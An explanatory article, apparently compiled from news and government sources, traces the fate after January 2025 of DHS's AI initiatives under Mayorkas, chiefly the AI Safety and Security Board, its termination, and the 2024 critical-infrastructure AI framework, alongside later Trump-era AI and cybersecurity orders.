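# What happened to Alejandro Mayorkas's DHS AI initiatives after January 2025

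## What had Mayorkas set up, and what did revoking Biden's AI order change?

Alejandro Mayorkas was US Secretary of Homeland Security from 2021 to January 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handles border control, immigration and disaster relief. One of its agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), helps protect critical infrastructure, meaning the 16 sectors (such as energy, water, finance and communications) whose failure would endanger the country. In his last year in office, Mayorkas started three main AI initiatives. In February 2024, DHS began recruiting the AI Corps, a team of about 50 AI specialists meant to work across its agencies. In April 2024, Mayorkas set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board (the Board), an advisory committee that he chaired. On November 14, 2024, DHS published the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework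 for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure" (the Framework), a set of voluntary recommendations.

All three appeared while an executive order from President Biden was pushing federal agencies to work on AI. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but it is not a statute, so a later president can cancel it without Congress. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. This removed the order's commands, but what happened to the work done under them depended on other decisions. The texts of the orders don't support the conclusion that Mayorkas's projects lost their legal basis and ended that day.

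### What Biden asked of DHS

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. The main tasks that the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) (EO 14110) gave to DHS were these, with most deadlines running from the date of signature:

- receive a yearly assessment of AI risks in each critical infrastructure sector from the agencies that oversee those sectors, the first within 90 days;
- within 180 days, work the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators;
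- establish the Board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the Secretary create and end advisory committees;
- run a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software outside national security systems, and report on the results within 270 days;
- evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and send the president recommendations on overseeing the models concerned;
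- design stress tests for the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders, and report on them every year;
- make it easier for foreign AI experts to come and stay, through changes to visa processing and to several immigration categories;
- build a program against AI-related theft of intellectual property;
- lead work with allies on AI risks to infrastructure that cross borders.

In section 10.2 of the order, Biden also told every agency to use its special hiring powers to bring in AI staff quickly, but that section does not mention an AI Corps. In section 4.3, on critical infrastructure, he asked for guidelines and a board but did not ask for the Framework by name.

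Most of these tasks had an end point, and DHS had finished some of them well before the change of administration, so revoking the order would have little effect on that work. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that on April 29, 2024, DHS released both its guidelines for infrastructure operators and its guidance on AI and weapons of mass destruction, in time for the 180-day deadlines.

Revoking an order has a much greater effect on unfinished work, which here included a task that has received less attention than the Board. Section 4.3(a)(iv) gave the president's national security adviser and budget director 240 days after DHS finished its guidelines to coordinate steps toward making all or part of them mandatory. Counting from the April release, that period ended around December 25, 2024, less than a month before Trump took office. The revocation ended the presidential instruction to make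 the guidelines mandatory, though they could remain as a voluntary document.

The order also gave DHS 270 days to write a plan for working with allies, then another 180 days to report to the president on cross-border risks. If DHS had used all of that time, the report would have been due on January 22, 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

### How Trump revoked the order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, EO 14110, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025) (EO 14148), which he signed on January 20, 2025. Section 2 revokes 78 orders and memoranda. EO 14110 is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. EO 14148's statement of purpose covers diversity programs, the border, climate policy and the economy, but doesn't mention AI.

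In section 3 of EO 14148, which covers implementation, Trump gave agency heads one immediate instruction, to end diversity, equity and inclusion programs. Under section 3(b), two White House officials, the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, were to review all federal actions taken under the 78 cancelled items and take steps to "rescind, replace, or amend" them where appropriate. Under section 3(c), the national security adviser was to review the national security memoranda issued during Biden's term. The order contains no instruction to DHS to withdraw an AI document or close an AI body.

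A more specific instruction came three days later, in the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) (EO 14179). It set a new policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and section 5 ordered a second review, this time only of actions taken under EO 14110. The process had three steps:

1. The president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser were to go through those actions with the relevant agency heads.
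2. They were to identify any that were, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it.
3. The agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

Trump told the reviewers to start immediately but set no date for them to finish, and he did not require them to publish anything.

EO 14179 has no clause revoking EO 14110, though many accounts credit it with the revocation. The mistake is understandable, because its first section states that "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", and its title, on removing barriers to AI leadership, sounds like the title of a repeal. But Section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which had already been revoked by January 23.

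EO 14148 revoked Biden's AI order, EO 14110, though Trump has also attributed the revocation to EO 14179. His letter to the Speaker of the House dated March 17, 2025, which Congress printed as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), names EO 14148. So does the editorial note to the US Code, reproduced on Counsel Stack's *Definitions* page, which cites section 2(ggg) of that order. But nine months after the letter, in an order against state AI laws published in the Federal Register (2025), Trump wrote that pursuant to EO 14179, "I revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry."

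EO 14110 had already been repealed when EO 14179 was issued. EO 14179 included section 5 because the repeal had left the products of EO 14110 in place.

### What revocation leaves standing

From January 20, 2025, EO 14110 no longer required DHS officials to do anything. Nobody outside government could force the department to continue the work, either. Like most executive orders, EO 14110 stated that it created no right enforceable in court, so even while it was in force, its tasks depended on the president wanting them done.

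Revoking Biden's order does not seem to have automatically ended the published documents, staff positions and committees. The best evidence is the wording of EO 14179, in which Trump told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind certain actions, and to grant whatever exemptions they could where that would take time. Those instructions would have been unnecessary if the actions had lapsed with the order. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda to agencies, M-24-10 and M-24-18, "as necessary", which implies that both were still in force.

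EO 14148 also provides, in section 4(a), that nothing in it impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". This is boilerplate that also appears in EO 14110 and EO 14179, so it doesn't show that Trump wanted to protect anything at DHS. But it does mean that the order left in place the powers Congress had given the Secretary, such as the power over advisory committees in section 871.

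Measures that also had another legal basis survived the revocation of EO 14110. Trump's letter to the Speaker contains an example. EO 14110 had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Trump reported that he had revoked EO 14110 and that the emergency "remains in effect", because the 2015 order had declared it and he had not revoked that order.

Mayorkas's three initiatives differed a good deal in this respect.

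| Initiative | Legal basis | Finished or continuing | What it needed to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Board | Section 4.3(a)(v) of EO 14110, and section 871 of the Homeland Security Act | Continuing | A Secretary willing to keep it, appoint members and call meetings |
| The Framework | DHS's general role in infrastructure protection; section 4.3 of EO 14110 did not ask for it by name | Finished in November 2024 | Nothing, to remain a published document; promotion, updates and willing companies, to have any effect |
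| The AI Corps | Federal hiring powers, which section 10.2 of EO 14110 urged agencies to use | Continuing | Money for salaries, permission to hire, and managers who wanted the staff |

The Board was the most exposed to the revocation because Biden had expressly ordered DHS to create it. The Secretary no longer had to have such a board, but still could. The Framework had never bound anybody, so the revocation lifted no obligations under it. The AI Corps consisted of federal employees, whose jobs depend on personnel law and budgets. Revoking the order that had encouraged their hiring did not dismiss them, but it did remove a reason to hire more.

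### What became of the yearly risk assessments

The sector assessments were the most substantial of the order's recurring duties, and they had no basis apart from the order, at least in the form that Biden gave them. Nine federal agencies share responsibility for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Each agency was to assess every year how AI might make its sectors more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and to send the assessment to DHS.

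The agencies did this once, in January 2024, when they submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked them against six basic steps of risk assessment in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and found that none completed all six. All of them identified uses of AI in the sector, and 16 identified ways to reduce the risks. But only one estimated how likely any of the risks was, and none combined likelihood with the size of the harm to arrive at a level of risk. Ten did not match remedies to particular risks, and the other seven did so only in part.

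Without likelihoods, an assessment can list dangers but can't rank them, which makes it less useful for deciding where to spend money. The agencies attributed the omission to the 90-day deadline and a shortage of data on a fast-moving technology. GAO partly blamed DHS for not requesting likelihoods in its template. The assessments still had some use, because CISA analyzed them together and DHS drew on that analysis for the guidelines it published in April 2024.

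CISA issued a better template in August 2024, but GAO found it still incomplete. GAO recommended that DHS fix the remaining gaps quickly, and DHS agreed. DHS expected the second round of assessments by the end of January 2025 and the improved guidance by March 31, two months too late to help with that round. Trump revoked EO 14110 nine days before the anniversary of the first deadline. There appears to be no public record of whether the agencies submitted a second round.

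DHS's statements since then concern the guidance. GAO still lists the recommendation from its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as open on the web page where it tracks it. In its explanation there, DHS cites National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), a separate Biden directive of April 2024 on protecting infrastructure generally, and does not mention the end of EO 14110. DHS told GAO that work on the memorandum has stopped while the administration reviews federal policy on preparedness and infrastructure. DHS did not expect the final guidance from that review until June 2026, and agencies would then need more time to plan before acting on it. As of February 2026, DHS's estimated date for the improved AI template was March 31, 2027, exactly two years later than first promised.

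DHS attributes the pause to *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which Trump signed on March 18, 2025. The order gave the national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September 2025, to review all critical infrastructure policies and recommend changes. It names NSM-22 as one of those policies but does not tell anyone to stop carrying it out during the review. The pause therefore looks more like a decision someone in the administration made about how to conduct the review than something the order required.

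The order to produce the assessments every year ended on January 20, 2025. DHS still has a completion date for the template that agencies would use to write them, although it could have told GAO that the recommendation no longer applied. If DHS meets that date, agencies will have better instructions for a task that no president currently orders them to perform, more than three years after the only known round of assessments. According to GAO, a defense act passed in January 2021 still requires agencies to assess risks to their sectors, and an agency could choose to include AI. As GAO describes it, the act does not require a yearly AI report.

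Agencies may also find it harder to consult industry than in the first round, when some drew on talks with outside stakeholders. In 2025 the Trump administration ended the previous legal framework for confidential coordination between government and companies on infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*.

Trump has since given DHS different AI work. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated June 2, 2026, directs the department, through CISA, to issue binding cybersecurity directives to civilian agencies and to help the Treasury set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It also has DHS help design a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. These tasks concern AI as a tool for attacking and defending computer systems. The order does not bring back the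 yearly sector assessments, which also covered how an AI system running part of a power grid or a water plant might fail on its own.

Biden also required DHS to report yearly on stress tests of DNA-synthesis screening. That requirement ended on the same day as the one for the assessments, and EO 14409 does not restore either.

### Did the section 5 review reach DHS?

The EO 14179 review appears to have produced no published findings on DHS, either listing department actions the reviewers found objectionable or stating that they had cleared any. Trump's later orders describe the outcome only in general terms. The December 2025 order in the Federal Register credits the administration with "updating existing Federal regulatory frameworks", and EO 14409 credits it with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. Neither order names a DHS document, board or team.

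The lack of a published record is only weak evidence that the review skipped DHS. Section 5 did not call for publication, and the reviewers could have settled the matter with the department in a meeting or an email. But without such a record, the review's existence is not enough to show that it caused any DHS initiative to stop after January 2025.

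## How was the AI Safety and Security Board ended?

DHS ended the Board in two steps, neither of which relied on Trump's AI orders. On January 20, 2025, Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee, which left the Board with no members but did not abolish it. In March his successor, Kristi Noem, abolished it and seven other bodies, citing an order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy.

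### What the Board was

Mayorkas announced the Board on April 26, 2024. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), its purpose was to advise the Secretary on keeping critical infrastructure secure and resilient as operators adopted AI. Its duties were "solely advisory in nature", so it had no power over companies or DHS.

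The Secretary chaired the Board without a vote, chose its vice chair and appointed up to 35 other members. They served two-year terms, renewable twice, but "at the pleasure of the Secretary", who could dismiss them at any time. Mayorkas exempted the Board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires such committees to meet in public, because he considered the subject sensitive.

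Mayorkas began the board with 22 members, named in a DHS press release that appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum represented companies that run infrastructure. Members from government included Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, and Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li were among those from civil society and universities. Executives dominated the board, as SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* pointed out, though Mayorkas had left out social media companies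 such as Meta and X.

The Board first met in early May 2024 and was supposed to meet quarterly. GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’* reports that, after the first meeting, Mayorkas said members had described the civil rights implications of AI as part of safety. The Board's main product was the November 2024 Framework.

### The January dismissals

Huffman ran DHS from the start of the new administration until the Senate confirmed Noem on January 25. In a memo of January 20, quoted in Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’*, he ordered "the termination of all current memberships on advisory committees within DHS, effective immediately". Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs* reports that Eric Geller, the reporter who published the memo, listed the AI Board among the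 bodies affected.

Huffman did not close any committee. He described what "future committee activities" would focus on and told the outgoing members they were "welcome to reapply", which would make little sense if he had meant to abolish the committees.

He gave general reasons, saying that DHS wanted to stop "the misuse of resources" and put national security first. HackSignal's *Trump Dismantles DHS Cybersecurity Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Campaign* quotes a blunter comment from a DHS spokesperson, who said the department would "no longer tolerate" committees whose agendas undermined its security mission, the president's program or Americans' constitutional rights. Neither statement contains a specific accusation against the AI Board.

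Brian Harrell, a DHS cybersecurity official in Trump's first term, told Defense One that such dismissals were "common with any new administration". In 2021, for example, the Biden administration removed most members of the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which advises the Secretary on the department's work in general, and Mayorkas then rebuilt it (The Washington Times, 2025). Huffman went further and dismissed the members of all the department's advisory councils.

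Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, made the fullest objection in a letter to Noem dated January 29. He accepted that presidents have a right to their own advisers but objected to dismissing everyone at once with no qualified replacements ready, which he called "brash and shortsighted". Congress had required some of the committees by law, including one on Great Lakes ship pilotage, so emptying them would delay work that DHS had to do. The dismissals had also disrupted the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hack of telecom companies. Peters asked Noem to reinstate the members or appoint qualified people quickly.

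Peters's argument about legal mandates did not apply to the AI Board, because Congress had never required the board. He mentioned it only in a table of committees attached to his letter.

None of the Board's first 22 members appears to have commented publicly on the dismissal. The recorded complaints come from people connected with other committees. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who had served on or worked with two of them, called the move dangerous and political in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025). He predicted that the new committees would tell DHS what Trump wanted to hear. DHS abolished Bellovin's two former committees seven weeks later.

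### Why there was a second step

The Board still existed on paper after January 20. The founding notice provided that abolishing the Board would automatically end all appointments to it, but not the reverse, so Noem could have appointed her own members and called a meeting.

The revocation of EO 14110 had not abolished the Board either, because the Board also rested on section 871 of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title. Under that section, the Secretary may establish advisory committees "as the Secretary may deem necessary" and exempt them from FACA.

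The founding notice names both EO 14110 and section 871 as the Board's authority. Peters's table lists only the order, which would mean the Board had lost its entire legal basis nine days before he wrote, yet he introduced the table as a list of "active" committees. The notice is better evidence because it is the department's own formal statement of the powers it was using.

Noem took the second step in the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The notice appeared in the Federal Register on March 13 and gave March 7 as the date the terminations took effect. Besides the AI Board, it ended:

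- the Homeland Security Academic Partnership Council;
- the Tribal Homeland Security Advisory Council;
- the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program;
- the Homeland Security Science and Technology Advisory Committee;
- the Cyber Investigations Advisory Board, which advised the Secret Service;
- the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC);
- the Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee.

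The notice describes the terminations as "in accordance with" Executive Order (EO) 14217, which Trump signed on February 19, 2025, to reduce the federal bureaucracy. According to the notice, the order gave three White House officials 30 days to identify additional "unnecessary governmental entities and Federal Advisory Committees" for the president to end. Noem acted 16 days into that period. The notice does not state whether the officials had identified the AI Board, so EO 14217 may have been more an occasion to end the board than an instruction to do so. DHS did not cite EO 14179 or the review of AI actions under section 5 of that order.

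Noem relied on FACA and section 871 for her legal authority. FACA is an odd authority to cite for the AI Board because Mayorkas had exempted the board from it, so her power to end the board must have come mainly from section 871. That section does not expressly mention abolishing a committee early, but it lets the Secretary have whatever committees she deems necessary, so she can presumably end one. The founding notice had also allowed for the board to be ended early.

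The choice of committees fits this reading. Peters's table lists 35 bodies, and none of the 20 that Congress created is in the March notice. Seven of the eight terminated bodies are in the table, and Peters listed section 871 as the authority for all of these except the AI Board. Noem was closing committees that the department had set up for itself, and she treated the AI Board as one of them.

In the notice, DHS said only that the terminations were in its "best interest". *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) quoted a statement that Noem had judged that CIPAC and seven other committees had each "fulfilled its purpose". That is questionable for the AI Board. It had helped to produce the Framework, but Mayorkas had also given it the continuing job of warning about "emergent risks", which were still appearing.

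The second step, formally abolishing the AI Board, changed little in practice. The board already had no members to give advice, and DHS could have left it empty indefinitely. DHS seems to have done roughly that with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Huffman emptied in January and Noem left out of the March notice. *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* (Barnabi) reported that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia was among the lawmakers who later urged DHS to re-establish that board. The main effect of abolishing the AI Board was that a later Secretary who wanted one would have to found it again and publish a new notice, instead of just appointing members.

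### The Board would soon have expired anyway

Section 871 also provides that any committee the Secretary establishes ends two years after its founding, unless the Secretary extends it in writing to a specified date. Each extension can last up to two years, and the Secretary can grant any number of them.

The founding notice does not give a separate date of establishment. DHS filed it on April 26, 2024, the day of the public announcement, and the Federal Register published it on April 29. Counting from the announcement, the Board would have expired around April 26, 2026, so Noem ended it a little over 13 months early. Even if she had not acted, the Board would have ended that spring unless a Secretary in the Trump administration signed an extension for a body that Biden had ordered and Mayorkas had designed.

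### Why one council survived and another did not

Noem did not object to advisory committees in general. Two days before the terminations took effect, she renewed the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which has the same legal basis, section 871, as CIPAC and the AI Board had.

| Body | When it was due to expire | What Noem did in March 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Advisory Council | March 11, 2025 | Renewed it until March 5, 2027 | New members in June 2025, first meeting on July 2 |
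| CIPAC | September 2026 | Abolished it | A replacement in July 2026 |
| AI Safety and Security Board | About April 26, 2026 | Abolished it | No known replacement |

The expiry dates don't explain her choices. The council had six days left on the charter set out in the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), and would have expired without any action from her. CIPAC had about 18 months left because Mayorkas had renewed it the previous September.

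The council gave Noem a general-purpose group that she could fill with allies. She cut its maximum size from 40 to 35 and set all terms at three years, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Committee Charter Renewal* (2025). HSToday's *President Trump Announces Appointments to the Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2025) lists 22 people, including Rudy Giuliani, the technology investor Marc Andreessen and the founder of Bikers for Trump, but nobody from the first AI Board. At their first meeting, Noem asked for advice on dismissing disloyal staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kristi Noem Looks to Fire Homeland Workers ‘Who Don’t Like Us’* (2025).

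From 2006, CIPAC let infrastructure operators discuss threats privately with federal agencies, under an exemption from FACA. After it ended in March 2025, the oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). No comparable complaint about the loss of the AI Board seems to have surfaced, perhaps because the Board had existed for less than a year and operators did not depend on it for their daily work.

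### Has DHS replaced either body?

DHS replaced CIPAC on July 1, 2026, almost 16 months after ending it and under a new Secretary, Markwayne Mullin. The replacement is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages its councils, which cover particular sectors, industries and regions, as well as problems that cross sectors. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that DHS created ANCHOR-CI for two years, with the option of renewal, and exempted it from FACA.

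ANCHOR-CI gives the government more control than CIPAC did. Under CIPAC, industries chose their own representatives, but CISA's director now makes the final decision on members. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wrote that ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections, while the trade outlet Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections and quoted two industry security officials who were worried about this. The two may be describing different protections, since ANCHOR-CI did keep the exemption from open-meeting rules.

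DHS does not appear to have created a successor to the AI Board. CISA could in principle set up a cross-sector council on AI within ANCHOR-CI, but there is no sign that it has. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 provides for voluntary model-sharing that gives the government access up to 30 days before other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Unlike the Board, this arrangement does not bring AI companies together with infrastructure operators and civil rights groups to advise the Secretary.

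## Did the framework for AI in critical infrastructure survive?

DHS does not appear to have withdrawn the Framework, and CISA still listed it on its website in September 2025. But there is no sign that DHS has updated it since Mayorkas left, and no company is known to have publicly adopted it. The Trump administration's newer work on AI and infrastructure mostly concerns cybersecurity, which is only part of what the Framework covers.

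### What DHS asked, and of whom

DHS addressed the Framework to five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society (such as universities, nonprofits, and labor unions), and the public sector. It sorted their responsibilities into five areas: securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and effects.

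The framework's recommendations were meant to reduce three kinds of risk: attacks that use AI against infrastructure, attacks on the AI systems that infrastructure relies on, and failures of AI systems that were badly designed or installed. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it was the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure.

Suppose a power company buys an AI system that forecasts demand and recommends which plants to run. A developer built the model, and it runs on rented cloud servers. Going by the summaries from another law firm, Alston & Bird, and in Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*, DHS would want the following from each group:

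- The cloud provider vets its hardware and software suppliers, protects its data centers, scans for vulnerabilities and agrees backup plans with the power company.
- The developer tests the system in ordinary and unusual conditions, checks it for dangerous capabilities, and tells the power company enough for it to assess the risks itself. If the model poses a heightened risk to the grid, the developer also supports an independent assessment.
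- The power company keeps people involved in decisions that could disrupt supply, protects customer data, tells the public how it uses AI, and monitors the system once it is running.
- Universities and consumer groups research ways to test AI for use in infrastructure and help to develop standards.
- Government agencies promote those standards, see that companies protect people's rights, and help the public in an emergency.

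Dividing the work makes sense because no single party can see the whole system. The power company probably can't inspect how the developer trained the model, and the developer doesn't know what happens in the control room. But the Framework was voluntary, so the power company could ignore its share without breaking any law. Morrison Foerster contrasted the Framework with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes legal requirements on high-risk uses of AI, including in infrastructure.

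### How Mayorkas expected it to last

Mayorkas told reporters at the launch that the Framework was "descriptive and not prescriptive", because detailed rules would not keep up with the technology. He also called it a "living document" that would change with the industry, according to Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure*. Boak (2024) pointed out in *Homeland Security Department releases framework* that private industry would have to put the Framework into practice.

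Mayorkas was counting on the Board to get the framework adopted. He said that all 23 members supported its practices, and he expected them to follow the guidelines in their own organizations and persuade others to do the same. He also hoped the framework would spread abroad. To encourage companies to cooperate, he said wide adoption could "ward off precipitous regulation" and legislation that moved too slowly for business.

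When reporters asked about the incoming administration, Mayorkas said that he hoped the Board would persist but that the Framework "will endure", according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. The outlet considered the Framework's future in the federal government uncertain because Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order.

Morrison Foerster was also fairly optimistic in January 2025, writing that the recommendations "may become industry standard", either through further government directives or because companies carried them forward on their own. The firm noted that industry had helped write the Framework and that Trump had taken an interest in protecting infrastructure supply chains in his first term.

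Both predictions depended on someone continuing to promote the Framework. Mayorkas had expected the Board to do this, but Noem abolished it. Former members could still promote the Framework, but no longer as DHS advisers.

The argument that voluntary practices could help companies avoid federal rules probably weakened too, since the president opposes such rules anyway. The White House fact sheet on the June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasted the administration's approach with Biden's "top-down" regulation. Companies still had to worry about state laws, though Trump was trying to limit those too.

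### Has DHS rescinded it?

There is no known notice rescinding the Framework. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*, an entry in an online policy tracker, still listed the Framework as "adopted" in December 2025 and showed no events after its release.

This is weak evidence, because the tracker's staff may not have looked at the entry again. DHS could also abandon a voluntary guide more quietly than it abolished the Board, by deleting a web page or never mentioning the guide again. The EO 14179 review of Biden-era AI actions doesn't show whether the framework survived, because it produced no published findings on DHS.

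### Is it still available?

In September 2025, CISA's *Partner AI Publications* web page listed the Framework first among DHS documents and still described it as "groundbreaking". This was probably because nobody had revised the page, not because the new administration endorsed the Framework. The page also listed Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked eight months earlier, and directed readers to the full scope of the "Biden-Harris Administration" actions on AI.

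The same goes for *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, an entry in the Homeland Security Digital Library. It was online in April 2026 and pointed readers to the full text. It also described the Board in the present tense, 13 months after Noem abolished it. These listings show that people could still find out about the Framework, but not that anyone at DHS was using it.

### Has anyone in government updated or cited it?

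DHS does not seem to have issued a revised version of the Framework, despite Mayorkas's plan for a living document. Apart from old listings like CISA's, there is no clear case of a federal body citing it since January 2025. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 (EO 14409) and the White House announcement of the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order created both deal with AI and critical infrastructure, but neither mentions the Framework.

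Some material on the web seems to present the November 2024 framework as new. In 2026, *DHS issues cross-sector AI roles framework for critical infrastructure*, an item on Breaking Agent, a news site for people who build AI agents, reported that DHS "has introduced" such a framework. The framework's name, five roles and three kinds of risk match those of the 2024 document, and the item identifies no new edition.

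The item also makes claims that the 2024 coverage doesn't support. It says governance in this area is "no longer purely advisory", although the Framework was voluntary. It also says DHS singled out AI agents, systems that act with some independence, as needing special treatment. The closest point in Alston & Bird's summary is a recommendation that developers have a strategy for identifying capabilities associated with "autonomous activity". The item appears to be a late and inaccurate account of the old Framework.

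### Did companies adopt it?

Praise for the Framework is much easier to find than evidence of adoption. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, called it "a powerful tool" in a statement quoted on IBM's website (Stone 2024, *DHS*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it correctly identified both opportunities and challenges. Both men sat on the Board that helped write it, so they were not independent judges, and neither statement committed a company to following the recommendations.

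The Framework got some early promotion in the water sector. Five days after its release, WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, told members about it in *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) and encouraged those using or considering AI to review it. Mayorkas had this kind of spread in mind, but utilities could review the document without changing how they run their plants.

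Adoption would be hard to measure in any case. Alston & Bird noted that the Framework includes practices that companies often treat as part of a reasonable security program, such as vetting suppliers and planning for incidents. A utility could follow much of the Framework without having heard of it. To show that the Framework had changed anything, a company would have to say it adopted the practices because of it. Without such statements, there is little to support Morrison Foerster's forecast, though some companies may have used the Framework privately.

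### What the government offers now

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave DHS two tasks close to the Framework's subject. DHS was to lead a new center for sharing information about AI security threats across infrastructure sectors, and to issue guidance to companies on dealing with AI-specific vulnerabilities. It is not clear how far the department has got with either.

CISA has also continued to publish guidance. In December 2025, it and several foreign partner agencies issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. They include human oversight and safe ways for equipment to keep running if the AI fails. These principles are probably the closest current federal equivalent to the Framework's advice for the power company, although they focus on operators and their equipment.

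The newest measures come from EO 14409. According to its text in the Federal Register, CISA had until July 2, 2026 to issue the binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA was also required to help infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. It is unclear whether CISA met the July 2 deadline.

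Access to a model may not help these operators much by itself. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, researcher Jam Kraprayoon pointed out that many hospitals have tight budgets and small security teams. Kraprayoon argued that hospitals also need tools that fit their work, and technical staff to help install them.

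#### The clearinghouse

The Treasury had the same deadline for setting up the clearinghouse. The administration launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle, and the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and prioritizing reports of software flaws.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs the platform that receives the reports and uses automation and AI to analyze and rank them. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws to fix first and work on the fixes. At launch, staff were still building a way to share the information without leaking it to attackers, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

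A month later, several experts doubted that Gold Eagle could handle the work. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, said the Carnegie Mellon team lacked funding for enough analysts. She also warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. But she thought a well-run clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected.

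Others objected to the arrangement itself. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software firm Corridor, said that Congress had already assigned CISA to raise awareness of software flaws, and that the government should restaff the agency instead. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at DHS, questioned the need for a separate clearinghouse when the government could put more resources into existing systems.

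Gold Eagle was also legally vulnerable because it relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the act's main protections for sharing information ran only until September 30, 2026. At the launch, a senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law.

#### The arrangement for frontier models

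Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary arrangement for sharing the most capable ("frontier") models. A White House official said they finished it by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4, and that those present agreed to the arrangement.

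The public has not seen the terms. Sources told Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the administration would give details only to participating companies. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), which said that even which models it covers remained an open question. Mayorkas's Framework was public, but the government had no way of knowing who followed it.

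#### How the scope compares

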